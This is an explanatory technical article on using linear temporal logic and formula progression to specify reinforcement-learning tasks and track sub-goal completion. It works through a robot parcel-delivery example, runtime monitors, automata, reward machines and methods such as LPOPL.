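# Tracking sub-goal completion in learned agents with temporal logic

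## What does it mean to state an agent's task in temporal logic?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing events in time, such as one event coming before another, an event eventually happening, or a condition never arising. Computer scientists first used it to check programs. More recently, reinforcement learning researchers have used LTL formulas to set tasks for agents, which are programs that learn how to act by trial and error. After each step the agent takes, a short procedure can rewrite the formula to cover only what the agent still has to do. The series of formulas then shows which sub-goals the agent has met and which remain. This record would help people supervise the agent if it is accurate and they can check it.

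### Why some tasks need memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent and its environment interact in steps. At step t, the environment is in state s_t and the agent chooses an action a_t. The agent then receives a numerical reward r_t, and the environment moves to a new state s_{t+1}. The agent chooses actions using its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected value of the discounted return, r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives earlier rewards more weight. This setting is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

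Many ordinary tasks break that assumption. Suppose a robot has to collect a parcel from a shelf and then deliver it at a door, and the state is just the robot's position. Halfway down the corridor, the robot should head for the shelf if it has no parcel yet and for the door if it has one. A policy that depends only on position can't distinguish these cases. The robot should also be rewarded for reaching the door only after it has collected the parcel, but a reward function that depends only on the current position and action would give the same reward either way. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li et al., 2021), which presents a method for training agents on many LTL tasks at once, makes the general point that a reward for completing an LTL task may depend on the whole sequence of states and actions, in which case the best policy has to take that history into account.

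A designer could add "has the parcel" to the state by hand, but each new task would need its own additions. A formula offers a general method, because a program can use it to compute a summary of progress to add to the state. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, turn the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine whose state changes with events and records how far the task has progressed. A policy without memory that takes both the environment's state and the automaton's state as input amounts to a policy with finite memory in the original environment.

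### Propositions, labels and traces

To write a formula, one must first choose a vocabulary of propositions. A proposition is a named event or condition, such as "parcel collected", that is true or false at every step. Vaezipoor and colleagues give the example of a smart home, with propositions for opening the living-room window, entering the living room and switching the stove on or off. These can be combined into an instruction such as "open the window, but stay out of the living room until the stove is off".

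A labelling function L gives each step a label, which is the set of propositions reported true at that step. In LTL2Action, L takes the current state and action and returns a subset of the vocabulary P, written L: S × A → 2^P. Vaezipoor and colleagues compare it to a collection of event detectors that fire when their propositions hold. Kwon and colleagues use a version that takes only the state. In both versions, the sequence of labels from a run of the agent is the run's trace. If the robot makes no proposition true in the first step, then collects the parcel (p), moves for a step, signs a log (l) and delivers (d), the trace is {}, {p}, {}, {l}, {d}.

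A trace leaves out nearly everything about the run, such as the route, the speed and the state of the battery. If two runs have the same trace, every formula is either true of both or false of both, however much the runs differ in other ways.

### The operators

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed temporal logic as a tool for proving programs correct, especially programs with no natural end, such as operating systems, which earlier methods had largely ignored. Pnueli argued that correctness reduces to two notions, invariance (a property holds throughout the run) and eventuality (whenever one situation arises, another follows at some point). His two basic operators, G and F, mean "always" and "eventually". LTL today takes "next" and "until" as its basic operators and defines G and F from them.

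A formula holds or fails at a position in an infinite trace σ = σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …, where each σᵢ is a label. The proposition p holds at position i if p belongs to σᵢ. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) have their ordinary meaning. For the temporal operators the definitions run as follows, where h stands for "robot enters the hazard":

- X φ ("next φ") holds at position i if φ holds at position i + 1. Example: X d, "the robot delivers at the next step".
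- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at position i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j. Example: ¬d U p, "the robot collects the parcel at some point and does not deliver before then".
- F φ ("eventually φ") holds at position i if φ holds there or at some later position. It abbreviates true U φ. Example: F p, "the robot collects the parcel sooner or later".
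- G φ ("always φ") holds at position i if φ holds there and at every later position. It abbreviates ¬F¬φ. Example: G ¬h, "the robot never enters the hazard".

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0.

Two features of these definitions often cause mistakes. First, U requires its right-hand side to be true at some point. In English, "no delivery until the parcel is collected" can be true of a robot that never collects anything, but the formula ¬d U p is false of that robot. Second, the present counts as part of the future. The formula F(p ∧ F d) looks like "collect, then deliver", but a single label that contains both p and d satisfies it. The formula F(p ∧ X F d) requires the delivery to come strictly later.

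### What a finite run can settle

The definitions use infinite traces, but a robot's run is finite. A finite run can still conclusively satisfy or violate some formulas, and *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines which ones. A finite trace is a bad prefix for a formula if every infinite continuation violates the formula, and a good prefix if every infinite continuation satisfies it. A formula is a safety formula if every trace that violates it begins with a bad prefix, and co-safe if every trace that satisfies it begins with a good prefix. A formula is therefore co-safe exactly when its negation is a safety formula.

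G ¬h is a safety formula because the first step into the hazard permanently violates it. F p is co-safe because the first collection permanently satisfies it. X d is both because the first two labels determine whether it holds. Pnueli's example of an operating system that grants every request, G(request → F grant), is neither. No finite trace can decide it, because an open request may still be granted, and a system that has granted every request so far may never grant the next one.

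Co-safety is a natural property to require of a task that an agent is supposed to finish, because it means that any success is certain by some definite step. Failure may never become certain. A robot that idles forever violates F p, but even after a thousand idle steps the outcome is still undecided, so someone has to impose a time limit from outside. LTL2Action gives the agent a reward of 1 when the trace so far guarantees that the formula is true, −1 when it guarantees that the formula is false, and 0 while the outcome is undecided. For a task such as G F green, "visit the green square infinitely often", the reward stays at 0 whatever the agent does.

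Whether a given formula is co-safe can be hard to determine. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input. In practice authors sidestep it by writing in a restricted syntax that guarantees co-safety:

φ ::= p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ | F φ

In the syntax for co-safe LTL, negation may appear only directly before a proposition, and G is not allowed. Without the limit on negation, one could write ¬F h, which is equivalent to G ¬h. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually cite Kupferman and Vardi for co-safe LTL. Kupferman and Vardi credit Sistla (1994), who showed that the dual syntax, which allows G but not F, yields only safety formulas.

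León and Belardinelli (2020), in *Extended Markov Games to Learn Multiple Tasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under this restriction, every trace that satisfies a formula has a finite prefix that is enough to show it. They compute a step by which the prefix is long enough, and every rule for computing it gives a finite number. For a bare proposition, it is the present step, and X adds one step. For a conjunction, it is the later of the steps for the two parts, and for a disjunction, the earlier of the steps for the parts that hold. For φ U ψ, it is the step by which the prefix is enough to show both that ψ holds at the first position where it is true and that φ holds at every earlier position.

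Every formula in the restricted syntax is co-safe, but some co-safe formulas fall outside it. For example, F p ∨ (h ∧ G ¬h) contains a G but is co-safe, because its second half contradicts itself and the formula is therefore equivalent to F p. Kupferman and Vardi discuss a related problem that matters more for record-keeping. Their example, adapted to the robot, is F(d ∧ (X h ∨ X ¬h)), or "deliver, and at the next step enter the hazard or don't". A single label containing d is already a good prefix, since the part in inner brackets is true of every trace. But a program that checks the formula clause by clause, without detecting the tautology, has to wait one more step. Kupferman and Vardi call a prefix informative if it contains the whole demonstration that the formula holds. Their results imply that every trace satisfying a formula in the restricted syntax has an informative prefix, though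 it may come later than the earliest good prefix, so a clause-by-clause check may report success late but does not miss it. Detecting every good prefix as soon as it occurs can require an automaton doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

More seriously, the restricted syntax rules out permanent prohibitions. Vaezipoor and colleagues give "go to red, then green, and do not touch blue" as an example of an LTL task, written F(red ∧ F green) ∧ G ¬blue. No finite run can complete this task, because the ban on blue stays in force forever, even after the agent has reached red and green. *Guiding Multi-agent Multi-task Reinforcement Learning by a Hierarchical Framework* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual workaround, which is to use U to let some event end the prohibition. Here that gives ¬blue U (red ∧ (¬blue U green)), which is a different task because the agent may touch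 blue after reaching green.

One can also keep the full syntax and evaluate formulas on traces that stop, as LTL on finite traces (LTLf) does. G ¬h is then true if no hazard occurs up to the last label. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that LTLf is less expressive than it may seem. León and Belardinelli write that co-safe LTL restricts the syntax of LTL, while LTLf restricts its semantics. They call the two equivalent, but this needs a qualification, because their translation relies on an extra proposition, Last, that is true only at the final step. G ¬h becomes ¬h U (Last ∧ ¬h), so whoever keeps the record has to know when the run is over, and until then "no hazard so far" is not a completed sub-goal. Recognizing a good prefix of a co-safe formula requires no such signal.

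### The parcel task

The following task is small enough to work through by hand. A robot must collect a parcel (p) and sign a log (l), in either order, before it delivers (d), and it must avoid a hazard (h) until delivery:

(¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) ∧ (¬d U l)

Read aloud, the three conjuncts are:

- ¬h U d: "The robot delivers at some point, and at no step before that does it enter the hazard."
- ¬d U p: "The robot collects the parcel at some point, and it makes no delivery before that."
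- ¬d U l: "The robot signs the log at some point, and it makes no delivery before that."

The parcel and log can come in either order because no conjunct contains both. Kwon and colleagues use a similar task, in which a robot collects an orange and a blue flag in any order and avoids a yellow one, but their formula lists the two possible orders as alternatives. For ten items, such a formula would have to list 3,628,800 orders, whereas a conjunction needs one short clause per item.

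Every negation in the parcel formula stands in front of a proposition and the only temporal operator is U, so the formula is co-safe. Some traces and their verdicts:

| Trace | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {p}, {l}, {d} | complete | parcel and log precede delivery, with no hazard |
| {l}, {}, {p}, {d}, {h} | complete at the fourth label | the hazard comes after delivery and changes nothing |
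| {p}, {d} | failed for good | delivery came before the log |
| {p}, {h} | failed for good | the hazard came before delivery |
| {p}, {}, {}, {} | undecided | log and delivery may still follow |

In the third trace the robot cannot repair its mistake by signing the log and delivering again, since ¬d U l rules out any delivery before the first signature. The formula is lenient in other places. U constrains only the steps before its right-hand side comes true, so a robot that enters the hazard at the same step as the delivery still completes the task. The stricter ¬h U (d ∧ ¬h) rules this out. The formula also does not require the robot to keep hold of the parcel. If the robot drops it on the stairs and reaches the door empty-handed, whether the task counts as complete depends on whether the detector for d checks what the robot is holding.

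For this task, a record consists of the original formula, the logged labels and the formula that remains after each step. A rewriting procedure called formula progression computes the remaining formula from the labels so far. An overseer, either a person or an independent program, reads the record to judge how far the robot has come. After {p}, the remaining formula should be equivalent to (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U l), which means the robot must sign the log, then deliver, and stay out of the hazard until delivery. The overseer can rely on the record only if three conditions hold.

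For the rewriting to be correct, any continuation of the run must satisfy the remaining formula if and only if the labels so far, followed by that continuation, satisfy the original formula. An overseer who has the formula and the labels can check this by repeating the rewriting, without access to the agent.

The labels must be true. If the detector outputs p when the gripper has closed without grasping the parcel, the requirement to collect the parcel disappears from the remaining formula and, in a task like this one, does not come back. Repeating the computation will not reveal the error, because it uses the same false label. When the rewriting is correct and the labels are true, the remaining formula matches the part of the task, as written, that is still unmet.

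The formula must also express what its author meant, which is easier to get wrong than its short notation suggests. When explaining how U can replace a permanent ban, Liu and colleagues translate ¬φ₂ U φ₁ as "φ₁ must always be false before φ₂ is true". This reverses the order, since the formula requires φ₂ to stay false until φ₁ is true. The same mistake with ¬d U p would turn "no delivery before the parcel" into "no parcel before the delivery".

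## How does formula progression work out what remains?

Formula progression takes a formula and one label and returns the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. A program tracking a run applies it at each step to the formula returned by the previous step. The program can then discard the label, because the new formula captures everything in the label that still matters to the task.

### The rewriting rules

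There is one rule for each way of building a formula. Vaezipoor and colleagues write prog(σ, φ) for the result of progressing the formula φ through the label σ, and give these rules:

- A proposition p becomes true if the label contains p, and false if it does not.
- A negation ¬φ becomes ¬prog(σ, φ).
- A conjunction φ ∧ ψ becomes prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ).
- X φ becomes φ.
- φ U ψ becomes prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ φ U ψ).

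The constants true and false progress to themselves, and the rule for ∨ has the same form as the rule for ∧.

A bare proposition concerns only the present step, so that step's label determines whether it is true. X φ is a statement about the next step, so when that step becomes the present, the X drops off and φ remains. φ U ψ holds now exactly when either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and φ U ψ holds from the next step onward. This second case is why the result of progressing φ U ψ can contain a copy of φ U ψ.

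F needs no separate rule, because F φ abbreviates true U φ. Putting true in place of φ, and φ in place of ψ, in the rule for U gives

prog(σ, F φ) = prog(σ, φ) ∨ (true ∧ F φ) = prog(σ, φ) ∨ F φ

If the label contains p, F p becomes true ∨ F p, which simplifies to true. Otherwise, it becomes false ∨ F p, which simplifies to F p. By the same reasoning, G φ, which is equivalent to ¬F¬φ, becomes prog(σ, φ) ∧ G φ, so a requirement that must always hold stays in the formula throughout the run.

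These calculations implicitly use simplifications such as true ∧ φ = φ and false ∨ φ = φ, but these are not always enough. Vaezipoor and colleagues give the example of "go to red and then to green", F(red ∧ F green), which becomes F green when the agent reaches red. With only these simplifications, the rules return F green ∨ F(red ∧ F green). The second alternative is redundant because any trace that contains red and then green also contains green, but a program needs rules about F to detect this. Vaezipoor and colleagues use Spot, a software library for temporal logic, to simplify the formula after every step.

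### Why the rewriting is correct

For every infinite trace σ, step i and formula φ, the rules ensure that φ holds at step i exactly when prog(σᵢ, φ) holds at step i + 1.

The proof goes through the rules one at a time, assuming that the property holds for the smaller parts of the formula. For φ U ψ, the definition of U means that the formula holds at step i exactly when ψ holds at i, or φ holds at i and φ U ψ holds at i + 1. By assumption, ψ holds at i exactly when prog(σᵢ, ψ) holds at i + 1, and the same is true of φ. Substituting these conditions gives the right-hand side of the rule for U. For ¬φ, the formula holds at i exactly when φ fails there, which happens exactly when prog(σᵢ, φ) fails at i + 1. This case needs the property to hold in both directions, because knowing only that a true formula stays true would not show that a false one stays false.

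Let φ₀ be the original formula and let φᵢ₊₁ = prog(σᵢ, φᵢ). Applying the property n times shows that the whole trace satisfies φ₀ exactly when the part from step n onward satisfies φₙ. If φₙ is true, every continuation satisfies φ₀, so the first n labels are a good prefix. If φₙ is false, they are a bad prefix. As long as the labels are right, both verdicts are correct and no later event can change them.

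The property covers every possible sequence of labels, including sequences the robot cannot produce. If the shelf is locked and the only key cannot be recovered, F p remains F p. The formula becomes false only when no sequence of labels could complete the task, so a remaining formula other than false is no evidence that the robot can still succeed.

### Where the method comes from

Progression began as a way to reduce the search done by a planning program. A forward-chaining planner tries sequences of actions from the starting situation, and most of them do not lead to a useful plan. In TLplan, presented by Bacchus and Kabanza in papers between 1996 and 2000, the user supplies advice as a temporal formula, for example that the plan should never take apart a stack of blocks that is already correct. The planner progresses this formula through each situation it considers and abandons a sequence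 as soon as the formula becomes false. *TALplanner*, a paper on a later planner for an unmanned aircraft project, describes progression as the basis of TLplan and compares it to a technique from theorem proving. Vaezipoor and colleagues credit Bacchus and Kabanza for the procedure. Robotics researchers still use it. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Kan, 2026) progresses co-safe formulas for tasks such as approaching, grasping and opening a toilet lid.

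Software testing uses a version of formula progression in monitors. A monitor is a program that observes another program as it runs and compares its events with a requirement. Havelund and Roşu (2001) proposed a rewriting algorithm for monitoring in *Monitoring Programs using Rewriting*, and Roşu and Havelund (2005) developed it further in *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification*. After each event, their monitor rewrites the requirement into a new one for the rest of the trace. They describe applying it to the 35,000-line C++ program that controls K9, a NASA rover. A test program generates plans for the rover, along with formulas that the execution of each plan has to satisfy, such as G(start(a) → F succeed(a)), "whenever action a starts, it eventually succeeds". The monitor then checks the execution traces against these formulas.

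Planners and software testers mostly check whether the formula has become false, but someone who has given a robot a task also wants to know when it becomes true.

### The parcel task, step by step

The robot's task is (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) ∧ (¬d U l): collect the parcel and sign the log before delivering, and avoid the hazard until delivery. Suppose that its run produces the labels {}, {l}, {p}, {d}. The rule for ∧ lets us progress each conjunct separately. On the empty label, ¬h U d becomes

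prog({}, d) ∨ (prog({}, ¬h) ∧ ¬h U d) = false ∨ (true ∧ ¬h U d) = ¬h U d

and the same calculation leaves ¬d U p and ¬d U l as they were. On {l}, the conjunct about the log becomes

prog({l}, l) ∨ (prog({l}, ¬d) ∧ ¬d U l) = true ∨ (true ∧ ¬d U l) = true

and drops out of the conjunction. The full run looks like this:

| Label | ¬h U d | ¬d U p | ¬d U l | Remaining formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {} | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) ∧ (¬d U l) |
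| {l} | unchanged | unchanged | true | (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) |
| {p} | unchanged | true | gone | ¬h U d |
| {d} | true | gone | gone | true |

If the robot delivers at the third step without the parcel, the label is {d} instead of {p}. The conjunct ¬d U p then becomes

prog({d}, p) ∨ (prog({d}, ¬d) ∧ ¬d U p) = false ∨ (false ∧ ¬d U p) = false

The same label turns ¬h U d into true, but the conjunction is still false because its other part is false. The label {h} at any step before delivery also makes the conjunction false, because ¬h U d becomes false ∨ (false ∧ ¬h U d), which simplifies to false. Since false progresses to itself, the robot can't complete the task whatever it does afterward.

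If the label at the third step is {p, d}, the formula becomes true, because the p in the label satisfies ¬d U p. If the detector reports once per second, a robot that drops an empty box at the door and picks up the parcel half a second later can produce this label. Progression uses the order of the labels and has no information about the order of events within a label.

### What the remaining formula leaves out

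The remaining formula lists the robot's outstanding obligations but doesn't show how the robot met earlier ones. For example, the remaining formula is ¬h U d after the labels {}, {l}, {p}, after {p}, {l}, after the single label {p, l}, and after a run in which the robot signed the log forty times before collecting the parcel. A robot whose whole task is ¬h U d starts with the same formula.

The remaining formula keeps everything the agent needs for the task because, by the correctness property, two histories with equivalent remaining formulas have exactly the same successful continuations. An overseer may want to know more, especially at the end of the run, when the formula is true for every success and false for every failure. A final formula of false doesn't show whether the robot entered the hazard or delivered too early. An overseer can work this out in one line from the last label and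 the formula one step before, so the record has to include the labels and every intermediate formula.

The formula can also get longer during a run in which nothing goes wrong. Roşu and Havelund use a traffic light with the requirement G(green → ¬red U yellow), which means "after green, no red until yellow". The formula stays the same until a green event arrives. It then becomes (¬red U yellow) ∧ G(green → ¬red U yellow), because yellow must now come, with no red before it. A yellow event restores the original formula, while a red one makes the formula false. Even in a co-safe task, when a robot starts on one branch of an instruction, the formula may gain requirements that did not appear separately before.

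### Contradictions that go unnoticed

Suppose that two people each add an ordering rule to a robot's task. One wants the robot to collect the parcel strictly before its first delivery and writes ¬d U (p ∧ ¬d). The other wants a delivery strictly before the first collection and writes ¬p U (d ∧ ¬p). No trace can satisfy

(¬d U (p ∧ ¬d)) ∧ (¬p U (d ∧ ¬p))

because each of the two events would have to come first. The extra ¬d and ¬p matter here. Without them, the label {p, d} would satisfy both rules at once.

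The task is impossible from the start, but progression does not reveal this. On the empty label, ¬d U (p ∧ ¬d) becomes false ∨ (true ∧ ¬d U (p ∧ ¬d)), which simplifies to the original formula, and the other conjunct is also unchanged. As long as the robot does nothing, the record shows two open sub-goals. When the robot collects the parcel, the label {p} makes ¬p U (d ∧ ¬p) false. In the record, this action appears to have caused the failure, although the robot could never have completed the task.

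Progression never detects some contradictions. F(X p ∧ X ¬p) requires a step whose successor both contains p and does not. Progressing it through any label gives (p ∧ ¬p) ∨ F(X p ∧ X ¬p), and a simplifier that deletes p ∧ ¬p returns the original formula. In a milder case from Roşu and Havelund, X X A ∧ X X ¬A is false from the beginning, but their rewriting reduces it to false only after two more events.

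The remedy is to test the remaining formula after every step. If the formula is unsatisfiable (no trace satisfies it), the run has already failed. If its negation is unsatisfiable, the run has already succeeded. This test is much harder than progression, which passes through the formula once per step. LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, and every known method for checking it takes exponential time in the worst case. Roşu and Havelund call such a check "very expensive" and consider letting users choose between immediate verdicts and a fast monitor.

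Testing only the original formula takes less computation and would have caught the two conflicting ordering rules, but it can miss a satisfiable formula that progresses into an unsatisfiable one. For example, let C stand for the contradictory pair above. The formula F d ∧ (¬l ∨ X C) is satisfiable, since the robot can deliver without signing the log at the first step. If it does sign the log at that step, the remaining formula is F d ∧ C, which the robot cannot satisfy, and the test will have given no warning.

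### Prefixes that contain their own proof

Kupferman and Vardi, who first published their analysis in 1999, offer a precise way to describe which verdicts a clause-by-clause procedure can find. The demonstration of success or failure that makes a prefix informative, which they call a witness, assigns subformulas to steps. For the prefix {l}, {p}, {d} of the parcel task, this is a witness of success:

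| Step | Label | Subformulas that have to hold at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {l} | the whole formula, ¬h U d, ¬d U p, ¬d U l, ¬h, ¬d, l |
| 2 | {p} | ¬h U d, ¬d U p, ¬h, p |
| 3 | {d} | ¬h U d, d |
| 4 | none yet | none |

Every proposition or negated proposition in a row must agree with that row's label. If a row contains a conjunction, it must also contain both parts. If a row contains φ U ψ, either it must also contain ψ, or it must contain φ and the next row must contain φ U ψ. The row after the last label must be empty, which means that nothing remains to be proved after the prefix. An overseer can check the table by comparing each row with its label and with the row below it. A witness of failure has the same form but starts from the negation of the formula.

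Progression in effect searches for all such tables at once. Kupferman and Vardi turn an LTL formula into an alternating automaton, a machine that can be in several states at the same time, with one state for each subformula. Its transitions are the progression rules, and the remaining formula describes the combinations of states that would still lead to acceptance. So if ¬ appears only directly before propositions, a program that uses only the simplification rules for true and false reaches true at the first informative good prefix, except in odd cases such as X true. A stronger simplifier may reach true sooner.

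How much this matters depends on the formula. Kupferman and Vardi sort safety formulas into three levels. A formula is intentionally safe if every bad prefix is informative, as with G p. It is accidentally safe if every trace that violates it has an informative bad prefix, though the earliest bad prefix may not be informative. Their example is G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), which is equivalent to G p. A formula is pathologically safe if some trace violates it but has no informative bad prefix. By this definition, the contradictory pair of ordering rules is pathologically safe, because every trace violates it and the trace of a robot that never does anything has no informative bad prefix.

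Kupferman and Vardi do not expect pathological formulas to appear often in practice, since they contain redundancy. That seems reasonable for a specification that one careful person writes, but a task assembled from several people's rules is more likely to contain an unnoticed conflict. When a pathological formula does appear, they suggest warning the user that the specification is needlessly complicated. A test for pathological safety needs only polynomial space and would run once, before the robot starts.

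### Satisfied, violated or open

While a run is in progress, it needs a verdict for outcomes that are still undecided. The LTL₃ semantics of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart counts good prefixes as satisfied, bad prefixes as violated, and all other finite traces as inconclusive. The *RuleRunner technical report* (2013) lists LTL₃ alongside several other proposals for evaluating formulas about infinite traces on runs that stop.

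Progression gives a conservative approximation of these verdicts. A remaining formula of true always means "satisfied", and false always means "violated". Any other formula usually means "open", but the outcome may already be settled if the simplifier has not reduced the formula to true or false. An agent that earns its reward when the formula becomes true can therefore receive the reward late.

Even a perfect "open" has to be read with care. Spot's *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor* discusses a monitor for G(press → red U green), "after a press, red until green". If red stays on forever and green never comes, the system breaks the requirement, but the monitor never reports a violation. In effect, it checks the weaker formula G(press → red W green), where W ("weak until") is like U except that it also accepts a trace on which the left-hand side holds forever. The same goes for the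 parcel. An overseer who steps in only when the remaining formula becomes false is enforcing

(¬h W d) ∧ (¬d W p) ∧ (¬d W l)

and a robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies that formula perfectly.

One can force a decision by assuming what happens after the run stops. Roşu and Havelund assume that the last state repeats forever. If the parcel run stops after {}, {l}, {p}, the remaining states are assumed to be {p}, {p}, {p} and so on. The parcel is never delivered, so the run has failed. They also considered treating every proposition as false (or as true) after the end, but this gives the same value to propositions that depend on each other, such as "gate up" and "gate down", which can't both be true or both be false. As with LTLf, the record then has to mark where the run ended.

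### From remaining formulas to a finite automaton

However long the robot runs, the parcel task can leave only six different remaining formulas. Four of them correspond to what the robot still has to fetch or sign, and the other two are true and false. Each label leads from one to another:

| Remaining formula | {p} | {l} | {d} | {h} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) ∧ (¬d U l) | (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U l) | (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) | false | false |
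| (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U l) | unchanged | ¬h U d | false | false |
| (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) | ¬h U d | unchanged | false | false |
| ¬h U d | unchanged | unchanged | true | false |

The empty label leaves the formula unchanged, and the same rules handle labels with several propositions. For instance, {p, l} leads from the first row directly to ¬h U d. The table is a finite automaton whose states are the remaining formulas and whose starting state is the original task. It accepts a run when it reaches the state true.

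The construction works for every LTL formula, provided that the program merges equivalent results. Progression only combines subformulas of the original formula with ∧, ∨ and ¬. If the original has n subformulas, at most 2^(2^n) of these combinations are distinct in propositional logic, so the list of states is finite. Without merging, the list may grow forever. For example, each label {p} adds another copy of F d to the result of progressing F(p ∧ X F d), giving F d ∨ F d ∨ F d ∨ …, and a program that treats these as different formulas will never finish the automaton.

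The automaton can be much larger than the formula. Suppose the robot has to collect k items in any order before delivery. The formula has one short conjunct per item plus one for the hazard, but the automaton has a separate state for every subset of items that may still be missing. Including the states for true and false, that makes 2^k + 2 states, or 1,026 for ten items.

An example from Kupferman and Vardi shows where doubly exponential growth comes from. A trace spells out a series of n-bit words, and eventually a marker appears. If another n-bit word comes directly after the marker, it must be one that appeared earlier. A formula whose length grows with n² can express this task. But at the marker, a deterministic automaton needs a different state for every possible set of words seen so far, because each set allows different endings. There are 2^n words and hence 2^(2^n) sets, which is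 more than four billion for n = 5.

A single remaining formula can also become very long. Roşu and Havelund show that its size is at most exponential in the size of the original, and that some formulas reach exponential size. The word example makes this plausible, because distinguishing 2^(2^n) possibilities takes 2^n bits in any notation. A program could still verify such a record by repeating the progression, but a person could not read the formula and say what the robot has left to do.

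Implementations handle the size differently. A program that progresses the formula during the run computes only the states it visits, at most one new state per step. Roşu and Havelund report that storing and reusing earlier rewrites made their monitor almost ten times as fast. They also describe a program that builds the complete automaton in advance and reduces it to the fewest possible states, using a validity checker to merge equivalent formulas. The slow logical checks happen before the run, so the finished monitor can report each verdict at the event that settles it, but the automaton may be too large to build. Spot also translates the formula into an automaton first, then deletes the parts from which acceptance is impossible. With the contradictory ordering rules, this deletes the whole automaton, which exposes the conflict before the robot moves.

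In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) build automata on demand and label each state with readable formulas. Conventional translations from LTL usually identify each state only by a number. One of the formulas comes from progression and describes what remains of the task. Tasks that recur forever, such as G F r, need a further formula because progression leaves them unchanged.

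### Reward machines

Reinforcement learning researchers often specify tasks that require memory by writing an automaton directly. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads labels and gives a reward on each transition. Its simple form has a set of states U, a starting state u₀, a transition function δ(u, σ) that gives the next state, and a reward function ρ(u, σ) that gives the reward for reading the label σ in state u. In more general versions, the reward can also depend on the environment's state and the agent's action. Vaezipoor and colleagues mention reward machines, which they credit to Toro Icarte and colleagues, as one of several formal languages for instructing agents.

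The parcel automaton becomes a reward machine when we attach a reward to each transition. A transition into true gives 1, a transition into false gives −1, and every other transition gives 0. The episode ends at either true or false. The agent gets the same rewards as it would if a program progressed the formula at every step and rewarded the agent when the formula became true or false. To choose well, the agent needs the machine's current state as part of its input, just as it would otherwise need the remaining formula.

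A designer can also write rewards that do not correspond to finishing anything. The machine might give a reward of 0.2 for signing the log, or a reward for every delivery in an endless series. This freedom is useful in training, but it makes the machine harder to read as a record of progress. Each state produced by progression has a formula that describes what is left to do. In a hand-written machine, the same situation may be called u₃, and an overseer has to trace the transitions out of u₃ to find which sub-goals the robot still has to meet.

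## How does an agent learn from the remaining formula?

An agent that receives the remaining formula as part of its input at every step can choose good actions without remembering earlier steps. LTL2Action, a 2021 method by Vaezipoor and colleagues, uses this idea to train a single agent that can follow formulas it did not see in training. It draws on a 2018 method that used progression but could only handle a fixed list of tasks, and on a 2020 method that could handle new formulas but left the agent to keep track of its own progress.

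### One value function per remaining formula

In *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on several co-safe tasks at once. Their method, LPOPL, uses Q-learning, in which the agent estimates Q(s, a), the discounted return expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. Once these estimates are accurate, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest value.

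LPOPL begins by listing every formula it might need. It progresses each task through every possible label, then progresses the results, and continues until no new formulas appear. For the parcel task, that makes four formulas, leaving out true and false. Each formula has its own Q-function. The agent acts on the Q-function of the current remaining formula, but after each step the program updates all of them. If action a leads from s to s′, the update for a formula ψ is

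Q_ψ(s, a) ← Q_ψ(s, a) + α(r + γ max_a′ Q_ψ′(s′, a′) − Q_ψ(s, a))

Here ψ′ is the result of progressing ψ through the new label, α is the learning rate, and r is 1 if ψ′ is true and 0 otherwise. If ψ′ is true or false, the term with γ drops out because nothing remains to be done.

The update takes the value of the next state from the Q-function for ψ′, the formula that remains after the step, so the agent learns to complete early sub-goals in a way that suits the later ones. The agent can also learn from its failures. A robot that delivers too early fails the parcel task, but the same delivery satisfies ¬h U d and improves the Q-function for that formula.

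Toro Icarte and colleagues tested LPOPL on grid maps modeled on Minecraft, with ten tasks such as making a bed (collect wood, use the toolshed, collect grass, use the workbench). Five maps were random. The researchers chose the other five from a pool of 1,000 because, on those maps, taking the shortest route to each sub-goal gave especially poor results for the whole task. LPOPL converged to the optimal solution on all ten tasks. A rival method that learned a separate policy for each proposition converged to worse solutions, most clearly on the five chosen maps. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to remove unnecessary ordering, for instance by letting the agent collect the grass at any time before using the workbench, the best achievable reward rose by 8%.

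LPOPL's weakness is the number of Q-functions it needs, which was 27 for the ten ordered tasks and 34 for the rewritten ones. In the worst case, the number grows exponentially with the length of the formula. If a task isn't on the original list and progression can't produce it from one that is, the agent has no Q-function for it and has to train again.

### A network in the shape of the formula

Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, designed an agent to follow new formulas without further training. The agent builds a neural network in the shape of the formula's syntax tree. Each operator and each proposition has its own small recurrent network, which carries a vector from one step to the next. The agent uses the same "until" network wherever U appears. These networks exchange information with their neighbors in the tree, and the agent chooses its action from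 the vector at the root.

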